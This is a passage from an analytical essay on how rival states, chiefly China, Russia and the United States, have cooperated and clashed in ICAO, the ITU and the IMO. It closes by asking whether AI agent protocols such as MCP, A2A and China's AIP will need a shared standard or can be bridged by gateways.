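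Recognition explains why all three dates fall after October 1971, but it explains the gaps between them less well. Beijing's delegates were in the Security Council within a month of the vote but did not take part in ICAO until 1974. By then China had bought ten Boeing 707s, signed a run of air agreements, and was about to open routes to Tokyo and Paris. Premier Zhou Enlai had also told planners in 1970 that China should stop depending on chartered foreign ships within a few years. These facts are consistent with China taking up each seat when it had a use for it, but also with a foreign ministry that was short of people after the Cultural Revolution and dealt with the UN first.

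The IMF is the better test, since the resolution covered it as much as the others. Taipei kept China's seat there until April 1980, and Beijing claimed it only after it had begun economic reforms and wanted loans. Beijing regarded the seat as rightfully its own, but it was evidently willing to wait more than eight years for it while it needed nothing that membership offered.

### Taiwan outside

Taiwan lost its place in the rule-making but still had to follow the rules, because its economy depends on trade. It writes ICAO's standards into its law and learns of changes through published documents, friendly governments and the airlines' association IATA, to which its carriers belong. The American aviation regulator rates Taiwan's safety oversight as meeting ICAO's standards. Taiwanese controllers still run the Taipei flight information region, the airspace around the island, which handled well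 over a million flights a year before the pandemic. Many Taiwanese shipowners register their ships in Panama, Liberia or Singapore. Taiwan has no vote in the ITU, which keeps the list of telephone codes, but other operators still honour its code, 886. Taiwan's main telecommunications company shares its communication satellites with a partner in Singapore, and Singapore can register them because it is an ITU member.

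These arrangements work on ordinary days but less well in disputes with China. In January 2018 Beijing opened northbound traffic on M503, a route close to the middle of the Taiwan Strait, without Taipei's agreement. Beijing said the route lies in airspace that Shanghai controls. Taipei thought the route was too close to its own traffic but had no delegate at ICAO to say so. When China fired missiles around the island in August 2022, Taiwan's aviation authority had to arrange detours directly with Japan and the Philippines.

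Taiwan has returned to ICAO once, in 2013, when the president of the Council invited its aviation chief to the Assembly as his guest, under the name "Chinese Taipei". ICAO has left Taiwan out of every Assembly since. By the next one, in 2016, Taiwan had elected a president, Tsai Ing-wen, whose party rejects Beijing's claim to the island. In January 2020, as the new coronavirus spread, ICAO blocked Twitter users who had asked about Taiwan, and the US State Department protested.

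Governments now argue over what the 1971 vote decided. Taipei and Washington point out that Resolution 2758 never mentions Taiwan and so cannot bar it from attending technical meetings. Beijing replies that expelling Taipei's representatives from all related organisations settled the matter. The record gives each side some support. Saudi Arabia and Tunisia each offered texts that would have kept a seat for the island's government, but neither came to a vote, so the Assembly did not choose between a separate Taiwanese seat and none. However, it refused to vote separately on the expulsion clause. I think the resolution legally decides who speaks for China and leaves observers to each organisation, but in practice Beijing's objections have counted for more.

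### Chinese officials at the top

China rose first in the IMO, the shipping organisation. Soon after it joined, members elected it to the IMO Council in the second category, for states with a large interest in seaborne trade. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Relation with the International Maritime Organization* (2003) dates its promotion to the top category, for providers of shipping services, to the sixteenth Assembly in 1989. It has held that place ever since, for 17 consecutive terms by the ministry's later count. China's growing fleet explains most of this rise.

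The ITU and ICAO both chose Chinese nationals to run their staffs. Zhao Houlin, an engineer who had worked at the ITU since 1986, was elected its secretary-general unopposed in 2014 and served until the end of 2022. Fang Liu, formerly of China's civil aviation administration, was ICAO's secretary-general from 2015 to 2021. Neither post carries a vote on standards, but both give control over staff, agendas and public statements. In 2019 Zhao used his post to dismiss American security warnings about the Chinese equipment maker Huawei as politics.

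Taiwan's exclusion from ICAO seems to depend more on China's weight among the member states than on who runs the secretariat. Critics sometimes blame Liu, but ICAO also did not invite Taiwan in 2022 or 2025, when a Colombian held her post.

### TD-SCDMA and WAPI

Chinese firms paid foreign patent holders for nearly every mobile phone they made in the 1990s, and the government wanted a standard of its own. In 1998 it submitted a third-generation system called TD-SCDMA to the ITU. The state-owned firm Datang had developed it with Siemens of Germany. The rival European and American systems used separate channels for sending and receiving. TD-SCDMA used a single channel and switched direction many times a second, which suits data traffic because the network can give downloads more of the time. The ITU accepted it in 2000 alongside the Western systems.

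TD-SCDMA's acceptance as an international standard did not create a market for it. In 2009 the government assigned it to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and gave the two competitors foreign systems. Almost no operator abroad adopted TD-SCDMA, so manufacturers had little reason to build phones for it. China Mobile had worse phones than its competitors, and its customers could not get an iPhone made for their network until January 2014. Foreign companies also held many of the patents on the standard.

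WAPI, a Chinese method of securing wireless networks, fared worse. In 2003 the government ordered every Wi-Fi device sold in China to use it from 2004. The encryption formula was secret, so foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of about two dozen Chinese companies that held it, and show them their designs. Intel said it would stop selling its Wi-Fi chips in China, and the American government complained at cabinet level. In April 2004 Beijing postponed the rule indefinitely. It then submitted WAPI to the International Organization for Standardization, whose members voted it down in 2006 in favour of the American-led alternative.

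US pressure and China's commercial interests both encouraged that retreat. Chinese factories were making laptops for the world market, and those laptops needed ordinary Wi-Fi.

### New IP

The proposal that alarmed Western governments most was "New IP", a replacement for the Internet Protocol, the rules by which computers address and forward packets of data. Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and the Chinese industry ministry asked the ITU to begin work on it in September 2019. They argued that today's internet cannot guarantee when packets will arrive, which would matter for remote surgery or holographic calls. New IP would also have let very different networks connect without a shared address format, and would have built checks on the sender's identity into the network itself.

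The Internet Engineering Task Force, the open body of engineers that maintains the existing protocol, responded in March 2020 that it had seen no evidence that the protocol needed replacing, and that a parallel one would damage the compatibility that makes the internet useful. Other Western critics objected to the ITU as the venue because it belongs to governments, whereas anyone can take part in the task force and no government votes there. The sharpest objection was about control. Early descriptions included a way for one network to signal another to cut off traffic from a particular address, which would help to stop floods of junk traffic but could be used just as effectively to cut off a dissident.

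Zhao Houlin was the ITU's secretary-general throughout this period, but its study groups never reached agreement on New IP. The proposal's sponsors dropped the name, though some of the ideas came back under other names.

### Spreading control, or ordinary industrial policy?

On one reading, New IP was part of a campaign to bring the internet under state authority. Beijing's stated doctrine of "internet sovereignty" supports this reading. It ranks governments above companies and civil society in deciding how networks run, according to *The Internet in China* (2019), a Made in China Journal interview with the media scholar Gianluigi Negro. In 2012 China was among 89 states that signed an ITU treaty which the United States and most of Europe refused to sign, partly because they thought it opened the way to government control of the internet. ITU recommendations are not binding, but they can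 matter because some poorer countries copy them into their own rules.

The other reading is that China is doing what industrial powers have always done in these organizations. France pushed SECAM on half of Europe to protect its television factories, and an American company managed Intelsat. Negro's work somewhat supports this reading. Negro (2020), in *The Rising Role of China in the Promotion of Multilateral Internet Governance*, covers the period from 1994, when China connected to the internet, to 2014, when Zhao won his election. Negro (2019), in *A history of Chinese Global Internet Governance*, found that Chinese participants considered the ITU more credible than ICANN, the American non-profit that manages internet names, but were ambivalent about taking part in either. He disputes the view that China's approach is isolationist.

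Neither reading explains everything. TD-SCDMA was about royalties and is hard to connect to censorship. New IP is harder to explain by commerce alone, given who sponsored it and where they proposed it. But China already filters its internet very effectively using the standard Internet Protocol, so it did not need a new one for that. New IP could have added international approval for networks built to filter content.

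The industrial reading fits fifth-generation mobile, or 5G, best. After TD-SCDMA, Chinese firms stopped asking for a separate system and worked to get their ideas into the common one through 3GPP, the partnership of American, European and Asian standards bodies that writes mobile specifications. In 2016 its members had to choose codes for correcting transmission errors. Huawei backed polar codes, and Qualcomm, the American chip designer, backed another kind, LDPC. The members chose LDPC for the data and polar codes for the control signals, and every 5G phone now uses both. Lenovo, a Chinese company, had supported LDPC in one of the votes, and Chinese internet users called it a traitor when they found out in 2018.

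Huawei could accept a partial victory because about half its revenue came from abroad that year. A purely Chinese 5G would have cut it off from those customers, much as TD-SCDMA had limited China Mobile's choice of phones. American companies soon faced a similar problem. In May 2019 Washington restricted exports to Huawei, and some of them stopped taking part in standards meetings where Huawei was present, for fear of breaking the law by sharing technology. Huawei's engineers then had fewer opponents in those meetings. In June 2020 the US Commerce Department changed the rule so that American companies could return.

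## What the organisations could not make members do

The three organisations' rules had mostly required little of their rival members. It was less clear what would happen if a member broke a serious rule, or if a majority wanted an expensive one. The ITU's members had already failed to stop Soviet jamming, and ICAO's members faced a much worse breach in 1983.

### Korean Air Lines flight 007

On 1 September 1983 a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747, flying from New York to Seoul, left its refuelling stop in Alaska and drifted about 500 kilometres off its route. It crossed the Kamchatka peninsula and Sakhalin island, two of the most sensitive military areas in the Soviet Far East. A Soviet fighter fired two missiles, at least one of which hit. The airliner crashed into the sea, killing all 269 people aboard.

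For two days the Soviet government denied knowing anything about the downed airliner. It then admitted, Brisson recounts, to the "termination" of what it called a spy plane that had ignored warnings. On 6 September the United States gave the UN Security Council Japanese transcripts of the fighter pilot's radio messages. The American delegation argued that the airliner's lights were on and that nobody had tried to identify it or make it land. A few days later the United States had to correct its transcript, because the pilot had reported firing bursts of cannon.

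Seventeen states proposed a resolution declaring such force incompatible with the rules of international behaviour. On 12 September it got nine votes, the minimum needed to pass. Poland and the Soviet Union voted against it, and China was among four states that abstained. The Soviet vote was a veto, so the resolution failed.

No member has a veto in ICAO. Canada and South Korea asked for an emergency meeting of its Council, which met on 15 and 16 September and deplored the attack over Soviet objections. The Chicago Convention requires the state where an accident happens to investigate it, and the Soviet Union had never told ICAO that it would depart from that rule. The Soviet Union refused to investigate, so the Council told ICAO's secretary-general to do so. He chose staff from countries not involved in the dispute.

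Their report came out in December. They found no sign that the airliner had been spying or that its crew knew they were off course, and they concluded that the Soviet side had taken it for an intelligence aircraft without trying to look at it properly. They could not establish why it had strayed, but suggested that the crew had either left the autopilot holding a fixed compass heading or entered a wrong position in the navigation system. ICAO's technical commission would not endorse either theory without the flight recorders.

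Soviet divers had recovered the recorders that autumn, and the government kept this secret for as long as the Soviet Union existed. In October 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, presented South Korea with what he said were the originals, and called the shootdown "the criminal act of a criminal regime". The containers were empty and the voice tape was a copy. Russia gave ICAO the real recorders in January 1993, and the investigators could then establish that the crew had flown on a constant heading without noticing. ICAO had no power to demand the recorders, and got them because the government had changed.

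On 6 March 1984, the ICAO Council condemned the Soviet use of force against Korean Air Lines Flight 007 as a breach of international law. It had no penalty to impose. In the weeks after the attack, several Western governments had separately suspended Aeroflot's landing rights for up to 60 days, and the international pilots' federation had urged its members not to fly to the Soviet Union for the same period. The bans must have ended before ICAO published its first report.

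Moscow therefore had little reason to leave. Under a clause that members drafted in 1947 with Franco's Spain in mind, ICAO can drop a member only if the UN expels it or the General Assembly recommends barring its government from UN agencies. No government tried to use this clause or started the formal dispute procedure, and the Soviet Union kept its seat on the Council. If it had left in protest, Aeroflot would still have needed permission to land in New York or Tokyo, and Soviet delegates would have missed the negotiations over the new rules on shooting at airliners.

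### What changed after 1983

Those negotiations produced Article 3 bis, which ICAO's Assembly adopted by consensus on 10 May 1984. It bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and from endangering the people aboard any they intercept. A state may still order an intruder to land. Many lawyers think the article restated a duty that states already had.

The article took more than fourteen years to come into force, on 1 October 1998, because 102 states had to ratify it first. The Soviet Union ratified it in August 1990. By 2011, according to Brisson, 140 states had accepted it and about 50 had not, including the United States.

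More practical changes came sooner. In March 1986 the Council added detailed standards for intercepting civil aircraft to ICAO's rules of the air, though the amendment only just reached the required two-thirds. The Soviet Union, Japan and the United States had meanwhile agreed to link the air traffic control centres around the North Pacific, so that a controller who saw an airliner straying could call the other side. These measures addressed a coordination problem. Shooting down a lost airliner by mistake had harmed Moscow and gained it nothing, and a phone line made the mistake less likely.

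Soviet forces did not shoot down another airliner before the country dissolved. That is only weak evidence that the new rules worked, since such attacks were rare. The previous one had been in 1978, also against a Korean airliner.

In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iran Air flight over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. ICAO's Council deplored the loss but did not condemn the United States, which later paid the victims' families $61.8 million. Unlike Moscow in the earlier case, Washington admitted the shootdown at once and cooperated with the investigation. But it also had far more friends on the Council than Moscow did, which very likely influenced the Council's response.

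### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people aboard died. Article 3 bis was already in force and bound Russia. A year later Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution to set up a criminal tribunal, much as the Soviet Union had vetoed the 1983 text. In 2022 a Dutch court sentenced three men, two of them Russians, to life in prison. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that Russia has refused to extradite them.

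This time Australia and the Netherlands did use ICAO's dispute procedure, bringing a case in March 2022. On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had broken its obligations, and the formal decision followed on 30 June. ICAO noted that the Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between members. Earlier cases had ended in settlements or in arguments over procedure.

Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September. According to the American Society of International Law, it mainly argues that the Chicago Convention does not apply during armed conflict, and it also disputes the evidence and the claim that it was responsible. The first argument has some basis, because Article 89 preserves the freedom of action of states affected by war. But it is awkward for Russia, which denied in 2014 that its forces were in the fighting.

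Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia's 'deplorable' MH17 appeal* quotes Russia as saying that appealing in no way means recognising the Council's decision, which Moscow calls void. The appeal is still useful to Russia, because under the convention it suspends the decision until the court rules. The court took two years to decide the last comparable appeal, which concerned the closure of Gulf airspace to Qatar. If Russia loses and still refuses to comply, ICAO's Assembly must suspend its voting rights, which is the heaviest penalty Russia faces within ICAO for the deaths of 298 people.

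### Interference with satellite navigation

Signals from distant navigation satellites are very weak when they reach an aircraft, and a modest transmitter on the ground can drown them out or imitate them. Airliners have other ways to navigate, so a crew that loses the signal can normally fly on, but with less margin for error.

In June 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden complained to ICAO's Council about repeated interference in their airspace. ICAO's *Summary of Decisions* (2025) records that the Council attributed the interference to Russia, urged it to keep to the convention, and asked it to report within thirty days of receiving a letter.

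The same meeting gave the six governments little reason to expect an answer. The Council had made decisions about similar interference from North Korea in 2012, 2016, 2024 and March 2025. North Korea had not answered the Council's latest letter, though the thirty-day limit had passed, and the interference had continued since October 2024. The Council agreed to report North Korea to the Assembly. The Assembly had already found Russia, Belarus and North Korea in breach of the convention in 2022, and three years later none of them had reported any corrective step to ICAO.

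The ITU has not stopped the interference either. Its Radio Regulations Board, the successor to the frequency registration board, handles complaints about interference with satellites. A Ukrainian news digest, h.ua's *Росія змагається за дві керівні посади в Міжнародному союзі електрозв'язку* (2026), reports that the ITU had upheld earlier complaints against Russia and that Lithuania was leading a proposal for stronger measures. As with the jamming of broadcasts, a government that wants a signal to fail loses nothing when it does. Russia's armed forces probably interfere with navigation partly to confuse Ukrainian drones, and the inconvenience to airline pilots in Finland will not make them stop.

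### Voting Russia out of office

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members have kept Russia in the organisations but refused to elect it to important positions, a penalty they did not use after the Soviet Union shot down flight 007.

| Election | What Russia sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ITU, 2022 | Secretary-general; Council seat | Lost both; 25 votes to 139 for the top post |
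| ICAO, 2022 | Council seat | Lost; 80 votes, six short |
| IMO, 2023 | Council seat | Lost |
| ICAO, 2025 | Council seat | Lost |
| IMO, 2025 | Council seat | Lost |
| ITU, 2026 | Radio Regulations Board; Council seat | Lost both |

The last of these elections took place in Doha on 16 November 2026, when five countries competed for their region's two board seats. Reuters' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026) reports 111 votes for Azerbaijan, 70 for Kazakhstan and 58 for Russia. A Russian board member would have helped judge complaints about Russian interference. Still, 58 governments voted for Russia in a secret ballot, and one UN diplomat told Reuters that Moscow's chances were improving because some states want normal trade and security relations again.

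These defeats matter most in ICAO, because its Council adopts the technical standards and Russia has had no vote on them since 2022.

Russia has nevertheless not left any of the three bodies. It voted in the IMO in October 2025, is using the Chicago Convention's own appeal procedure, and was campaigning for ITU office weeks ago. Its airlines still fly to Turkey, China and the Gulf, and it exports oil by sea and operates satellites, so it would need most of the rules even if it left. As a member it pays dues and suffers some embarrassment, but if it left it would have to deal separately with each of those countries on matters that the common rules now settle.

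### A rule that costs money

Members can frustrate a majority by breaking an agreed rule, but a majority can also fail to get a rule adopted at all, as has happened so far with the IMO's plan for shipping emissions. Ships produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases, and in 2023 the IMO's members set a goal of net zero by or around 2050. Their main tool was to be the Net-Zero Framework, an amendment to the pollution treaty MARPOL that combines a fuel standard with a price on emissions.

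The draft sets two limits on how much greenhouse gas a ship may cause per unit of energy it uses. In 2028 they would be 4% and 17% below the 2008 average of 93.3 grams per megajoule. A ship would pay $380 a tonne for emissions above the looser limit and $100 a tonne for those between the two. A ship burning heavy fuel oil that matches the 2008 average would pay about $106 per tonne of fuel. Each tonne contains about 40,200 megajoules, so it would cause 0.15 tonnes of emissions above the looser limit, costing $57, and 0.49 tonnes between the limits, costing $49. By 2035 the limits would be 30% and 43% below the average, and at unchanged prices the same ship would pay about $476 per tonne of fuel, roughly what the fuel itself has often cost.

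That is far more than IMO members have usually asked of shipowners, and unlike the tanker rules of the 1970s it would reach nearly every large ship. It is also a cooperation problem, since every shipowner would like the others to pay for clean fuel. The IMO could address this by having ports apply the charge to all ships, whatever their flag. The difficulty was getting governments to adopt the charge.

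In April 2025 they approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with China, India, Japan and the European Union in favour, according to India Shipping News' *US fails to block world’s first global carbon price, but adoption delayed*. The United States had already walked out of the meeting. Over the following months it threatened to retaliate against other governments with sanctions, tariffs, port fees and limits on crew visas, according to The Maritime Executive, a trade magazine. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the plan a "European-led neocolonial export of global climate regulations".

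Governments met again in London in October to adopt the Net-Zero Framework. Brazil asked for a vote on the framework, and Saudi Arabia asked for a vote on adjourning the session for a year. The environmental coalition Seas At Risk explains that the IMO's rules put procedural motions first, so members voted on the adjournment and did not vote on the framework. Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year* reports that members chose the delay by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

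| | April 2025: approve the draft | October 2025: delay for a year |
|---|---|---|
| China, India | For | For |
| Japan, South Korea | For | Abstained |
| Greece, Cyprus | For | Abstained |
| Rest of the EU | For | Against |
| Saudi Arabia | Against | For |
| United States | Absent | For |

The engine-makers' association CIMAC notes that Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping interests, broke with the rest of the EU. American pressure surely explains some of the movement between April and October, though governments rarely admit to giving in to threats. Opponents sought a delay, which required half the votes, even though little more than a third would have defeated the framework, because adoption needed a two-thirds majority. They may have doubted that even a third would vote against the framework itself. A delay also suited governments like China's, which said it supported the framework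 and could now avoid choosing between the framework and Washington.

The framework's supporters also worried that states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can cancel an adopted amendment by objecting in writing, as The Maritime Executive noted. Liberia, which once won a committee seat because of its tonnage, was among the opponents and now has a good part of the tonnage needed to cancel an amendment.

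The extra year did not produce agreement. After a session in spring 2026, the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said members were "back on track", and IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) gave 4 December as the date for resuming the postponed session. Members never resumed it, and ended their meeting that day with a three-page outline that Dominguez said was "not agreed text", according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). The United States and Saudi Arabia again led the opposition, and the chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, Laura DiBella, reportedly threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from countries that supported the plan.

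Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline would replace the two limits with one, at least at first. Nobody has yet said what that limit would be. Companies that missed the target could also invest the money they owed in clean shipping projects instead of paying it into a common fund, so they might earn a return on it. A delegate close to the talks said that no one really knew how this option would work. Tonga warned that the text merely postponed the main fights.

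Members plan to negotiate over a new legal text in April 2027 and could return to the adoption vote that October. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, telling reporters that a split now would make it harder to write the guidelines and certificates that the rules need. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, also reports that shipowners want any IMO charge to replace regional ones, such as the carbon price the EU already collects from ships that call at its ports. Regional charges may be the framework's best hope, because if enough ports impose their own, a single global price could seem cheaper to the countries now blocking it.

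Members argued over who would pay, and the split did not follow the usual rivalries. The United States, Russia and China all voted for the delay in October 2025, though China said it favoured the framework itself.

### Failure, or the reason the bodies lasted?

Rivals have mostly kept the rules that protect their own traffic. Russian controllers still guide foreign airliners across Siberia, and Russian captains still carry the certificates that port officials in Turkey and India ask to see. Rivals broke the rules when doing so served a military purpose and other people bore the consequences. The duty to investigate achieved almost nothing when the state responsible for investigating had fired the missile.

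Condemnation without expulsion has a poor record of restraining governments. In 1984 the ICAO Council condemned the Soviet Union for shooting down an airliner, and it later found Russia responsible for shooting down another in 2014. At best, condemnation sometimes led to useful technical changes, such as the interception standards of 1986.

People who defend the practice say that it kept everyone inside, and they are partly right. Australia and the Netherlands could bring their case only because Russia still belonged to ICAO. Russia gave the flight recorders to an organisation it had never left, and that organisation could reopen its old investigation. If ICAO had expelled the Soviet Union in 1983, foreign pilots would still have flown near Soviet airspace, but with fewer agreed rules for doing so.

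But stricter organisations would not necessarily have collapsed. Members of the ITU shut South Africa out of their conferences in 1973 because of apartheid, and neither the union nor South Africa's telephone links broke down. No superpower has been shut out in the same way. South Africa's case suggests that these bodies can survive excluding a member, at least a small one, and that much of the technical cooperation continues. If so, Russia's defenders probably overestimate the damage that expelling it would do, and its critics are probably too hopeful that expulsion would change its behaviour.

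## Where rival AI powers need their systems to work together

Russia has stayed in the ITU, ICAO and the IMO despite losing a series of elections there, because its airlines, tankers and satellites need the rules. Whether the United States and China have a similar need in AI depends on the activity. Proposals for common rules mostly concern four activities. In the first, AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, exchange messages and prove who they are. In the other three, developers test models by shared methods, companies and governments warn each other about incidents, and governments limit the training or release of dangerous models.

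| Activity | What a power loses outside a common rule | Would a gateway do instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchanging messages | Some convenience in trade with the other side | Yes for message formats, less well for identity |
| Testing models | Time spent on a second set of tests, and a say over the method | Mostly, since a developer can run the other side's tests |
| Warning about incidents | Confidential warnings, but not public ones | Yes, a contact point between governments |
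| Limiting training or release | Nothing directly, and it keeps its freedom to build | No, because anyone can copy a published model across a border |

Agents are the strongest evidence that AI will repeat the history of radio, because American and Chinese companies already share some agent software.

### Who writes the agent protocols

An agent protocol sets the format in which an AI agent exchanges requests and answers with other programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools such as a calendar or a database. The American company Anthropic released it in November 2024, and it has become the predominant agent protocol, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026). Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent pass a task to another. Each agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, so that other agents can send it work.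 *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) treats the protocols as layers of one system, each with its own job. Two countries could therefore share the protocol for one layer and use different protocols for another.

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts open-source software. OpenAI, Anthropic and Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Bloomberg and Cloudflare backed it. All eight companies are American. The Agentic AI Foundation opened in December 2025 with fewer than 40 members and had more than 250 by the following August, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

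Chinese companies joined the Agentic AI Foundation quickly. In February it announced that Huawei and Lenovo had become Gold Members, a tier above Silver and Associate (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Alibaba joined them in August (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members*, 2026). In October the foundation took on four new projects, with contributions from Alibaba, Anthropic, Hugging Face and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

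Chinese companies have less formal say than American ones, at least over the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. An undated copy of its governance rules gives eight companies one seat each on its steering committee. Seven are American and the eighth is SAP of Germany. The committee can change this after the project's first eighteen months. The chair of the foundation's governing board, David Nalley, works for AWS, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026).

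Chinese companies use A2A anyway. Huawei uses it to connect Celia, the assistant built into its phones, to the agents inside other companies' apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone makers' assistants in the same way, so that a user can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call. Anyone can copy the code without joining the foundation, so a company that stays out mainly gives up influence over the next version. An assistant in Shanghai that opens WeChat on the same phone also sends nothing to the United States. These companies chose A2A because it was free and it worked, not because they needed to reach Americans.

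### What the two governments are doing

On 26 June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China announced seven technical documents, numbered GB/Z 185-2026, which introduce a domestic protocol called Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP). They cover how agents describe themselves, find one another, exchange messages and call tools, so they overlap with both A2A and MCP. They also define an identity code for each agent. The documents are guidance for now, but the administration plans to make the code mandatory after pilot tests, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, warns that every agent operating in China may soon need such a code. It also expects China to take its protocols to the ITU and to ISO and IEC, the two bodies that write most industrial standards. PolicyCN's *standardising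 application and innovative development of AI agents* summarises a Chinese policy paper that also promotes AIP and raises the idea of a registration platform.

The American government has left the protocols to companies. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published in February 2026, the US standards institute NIST promises to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. It also mentions "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" and American leadership in international standards bodies. The government has little reason to design its own protocol, because American companies wrote the ones Huawei uses.

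Each government would like the rest of the world to adopt its side's rules. This is a coordination problem, except that each can also apply its own rules at home and lose very little.

### One room in Vienna

American and Chinese engineers come closest to working on the same text at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that saw no need for New IP. On 23 July 2026 it held a session in Vienna on whether to set up a working group on agent communication. IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) lists engineers from Cisco and Alibaba as joint presenters of one part of the proposal, and engineers from Nokia, China Mobile and Huawei as presenters of another. An earlier framework, Sarker, Reddy and colleagues' *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)* (2026), also had authors from Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba's cloud business, but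 none from an American company.

The proposers wanted a new layer between the agent protocols and the network to keep track of long conversations among several agents. The chairs then asked for non-binding shows of hands.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 |
| Form a working group? | 154 | 51 |
| Is the proposed scope right? | 38 | 124 |
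| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 |
| Would you implement the result? | 42 | 28 |

The last two rows are the most useful for judging need. More than three times as many people offered to write the standard as to build it. One participant asked why the MCP and A2A communities, which already handle long conversations, would rebuild their systems on a new layer. Another pointed out that the next version of MCP would drop its own session feature, so the most popular protocol was moving away from the idea. The objections were mostly about engineering, and the proposal had backers from both countries, so rivalry does not seem to have caused the doubts.

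### An order from Shenzhen to Ohio

Suppose a factory in Shenzhen uses a purchasing agent to buy $40,000 worth of sensors from a company in Ohio. The factory's agent uses the Chinese protocol, and the company's sales agent uses A2A. The steps below roughly follow the sequence Sarker and colleagues set out.

1. **Finding the seller.** An A2A agent posts its card at a standard address on its owner's website, so the buyer has to know the website already. There is no shared directory that covers both countries.
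2. **Proving identity.** Since March 2026 the A2A specification has let a company sign its card cryptographically. A signature shows who holds the key. It does not show whether the holder is solvent, or whether American export law forbids the sale.
3. **Proving authority.** The seller wants to know that the factory allowed its agent to spend $40,000. A2A relies on OAuth 2.0, an existing internet standard for granting limited access. But Sarker and colleagues point out that it defines no way to pass authority along a chain of agents. If the factory's agent hired another agent to negotiate, the seller could not check what the factory had let that second agent do.
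4. **Agreeing terms.** Price, quantity and delivery date mean the same in either protocol, so a converter only has to move them from one set of fields to another.
5. **Paying.** Google Cloud and PayPal have built a payment protocol on top of A2A, but the factory could also send an ordinary bank transfer.
6. **Settling a dispute.** If the factory denies placing the order, someone has to show who was responsible. At the Vienna session, one participant noted that an agent's credentials expire, and that an audit is worth little if nobody can identify who answers for the agent.

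The two companies could do business today without any common rule. The factory's buyer would open an account on the seller's website, a person would check the paperwork, and the agents would handle the rest. A common protocol would save them that person's time.

A gateway between the two systems would reduce the cost. It would rewrite each message in the other side's format and confirm who sent it. Rewriting is the easier job, but it breaks the message's signature, which is a number calculated from the exact text. The gateway would have to sign the new version itself, and the Ohio company would then have to trust whoever runs the gateway. The gateway could also pass on the original message, but the Ohio company would still need a reason to trust the Chinese register that issued the factory's identity code. A gateway can't supply that reason, so the two governments, or two payment companies,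 would have to agree to recognise each other's registers, much as two airlines' governments once settled safety rules in a bilateral treaty.

Chinese engineers from China Telecom, a Beijing university, a Beijing laboratory and a software company have already proposed related gateways. Their *Multi-agent Collaboration Protocol Suite* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes "agent gateways" that register agents, authenticate them and manage what they can do. The IETF's *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (DMSC)* request for work on such gateways cites an open-source project called AIP, which is also the name of the national protocol. These gateways are meant to help agents on different networks cooperate, but the design would also suit a government that wanted a checkpoint for foreign agents.

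Suppose, to use invented figures, that having a person check an order costs $20, while a gateway costs $5 million a year plus $1 an order. The gateway is cheaper once the two countries' agents exchange more than about 263,000 orders a year. At a million orders a year, manual checks would cost $20 million and the gateway $6 million. Replacing the gateway with a single identity system for both countries could save at most that $6 million a year. If converting every agent in China to the shared system cost more than that each year, Beijing would do better to keep the gateway, unless it wanted something else from joining.

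### Radio, or domestic flights?

People who expect agents to force a common standard argue that without one, every developer has to write a separate connection to every other developer's agents. An engineer at the Vienna session called this the "n-squared" problem. With 20 kinds of agent, connecting every pair takes 190 converters, while a common format takes 20, one for each kind.

This is a strong argument for a standard within a market, and it explains why IBM merged its own agent protocol into A2A in August 2025. It is a much weaker argument for rivals sharing a standard. Suppose ten of the 20 kinds are Chinese and ten American, and each country has a common format. The two countries then need 20 converters plus one gateway between the formats, which is only one more than they would need with a single global standard.

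Translation is also easy because MCP and A2A both run on the web's existing standards for sending and encrypting data, which Chinese systems use too. If Beijing had built a separate internet in the 1990s, a purchasing agent would find it much harder to work across the two networks.

Translation would work badly in some cases. Engineers at Cisco and Alibaba gave the example of an agent booking a business trip when the user tells it to cancel the hotel but keep the flight. The cancellation has to overtake data already on its way and reach every agent working on the hotel, including other companies' agents. A gateway that converts finished messages one at a time could deliver the cancellation too late. Live speech and video are even harder for a gateway to handle. These uses give companies a reason to want the same protocol, but mostly for services where agents work together constantly, and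 American and Chinese companies run few of those together.

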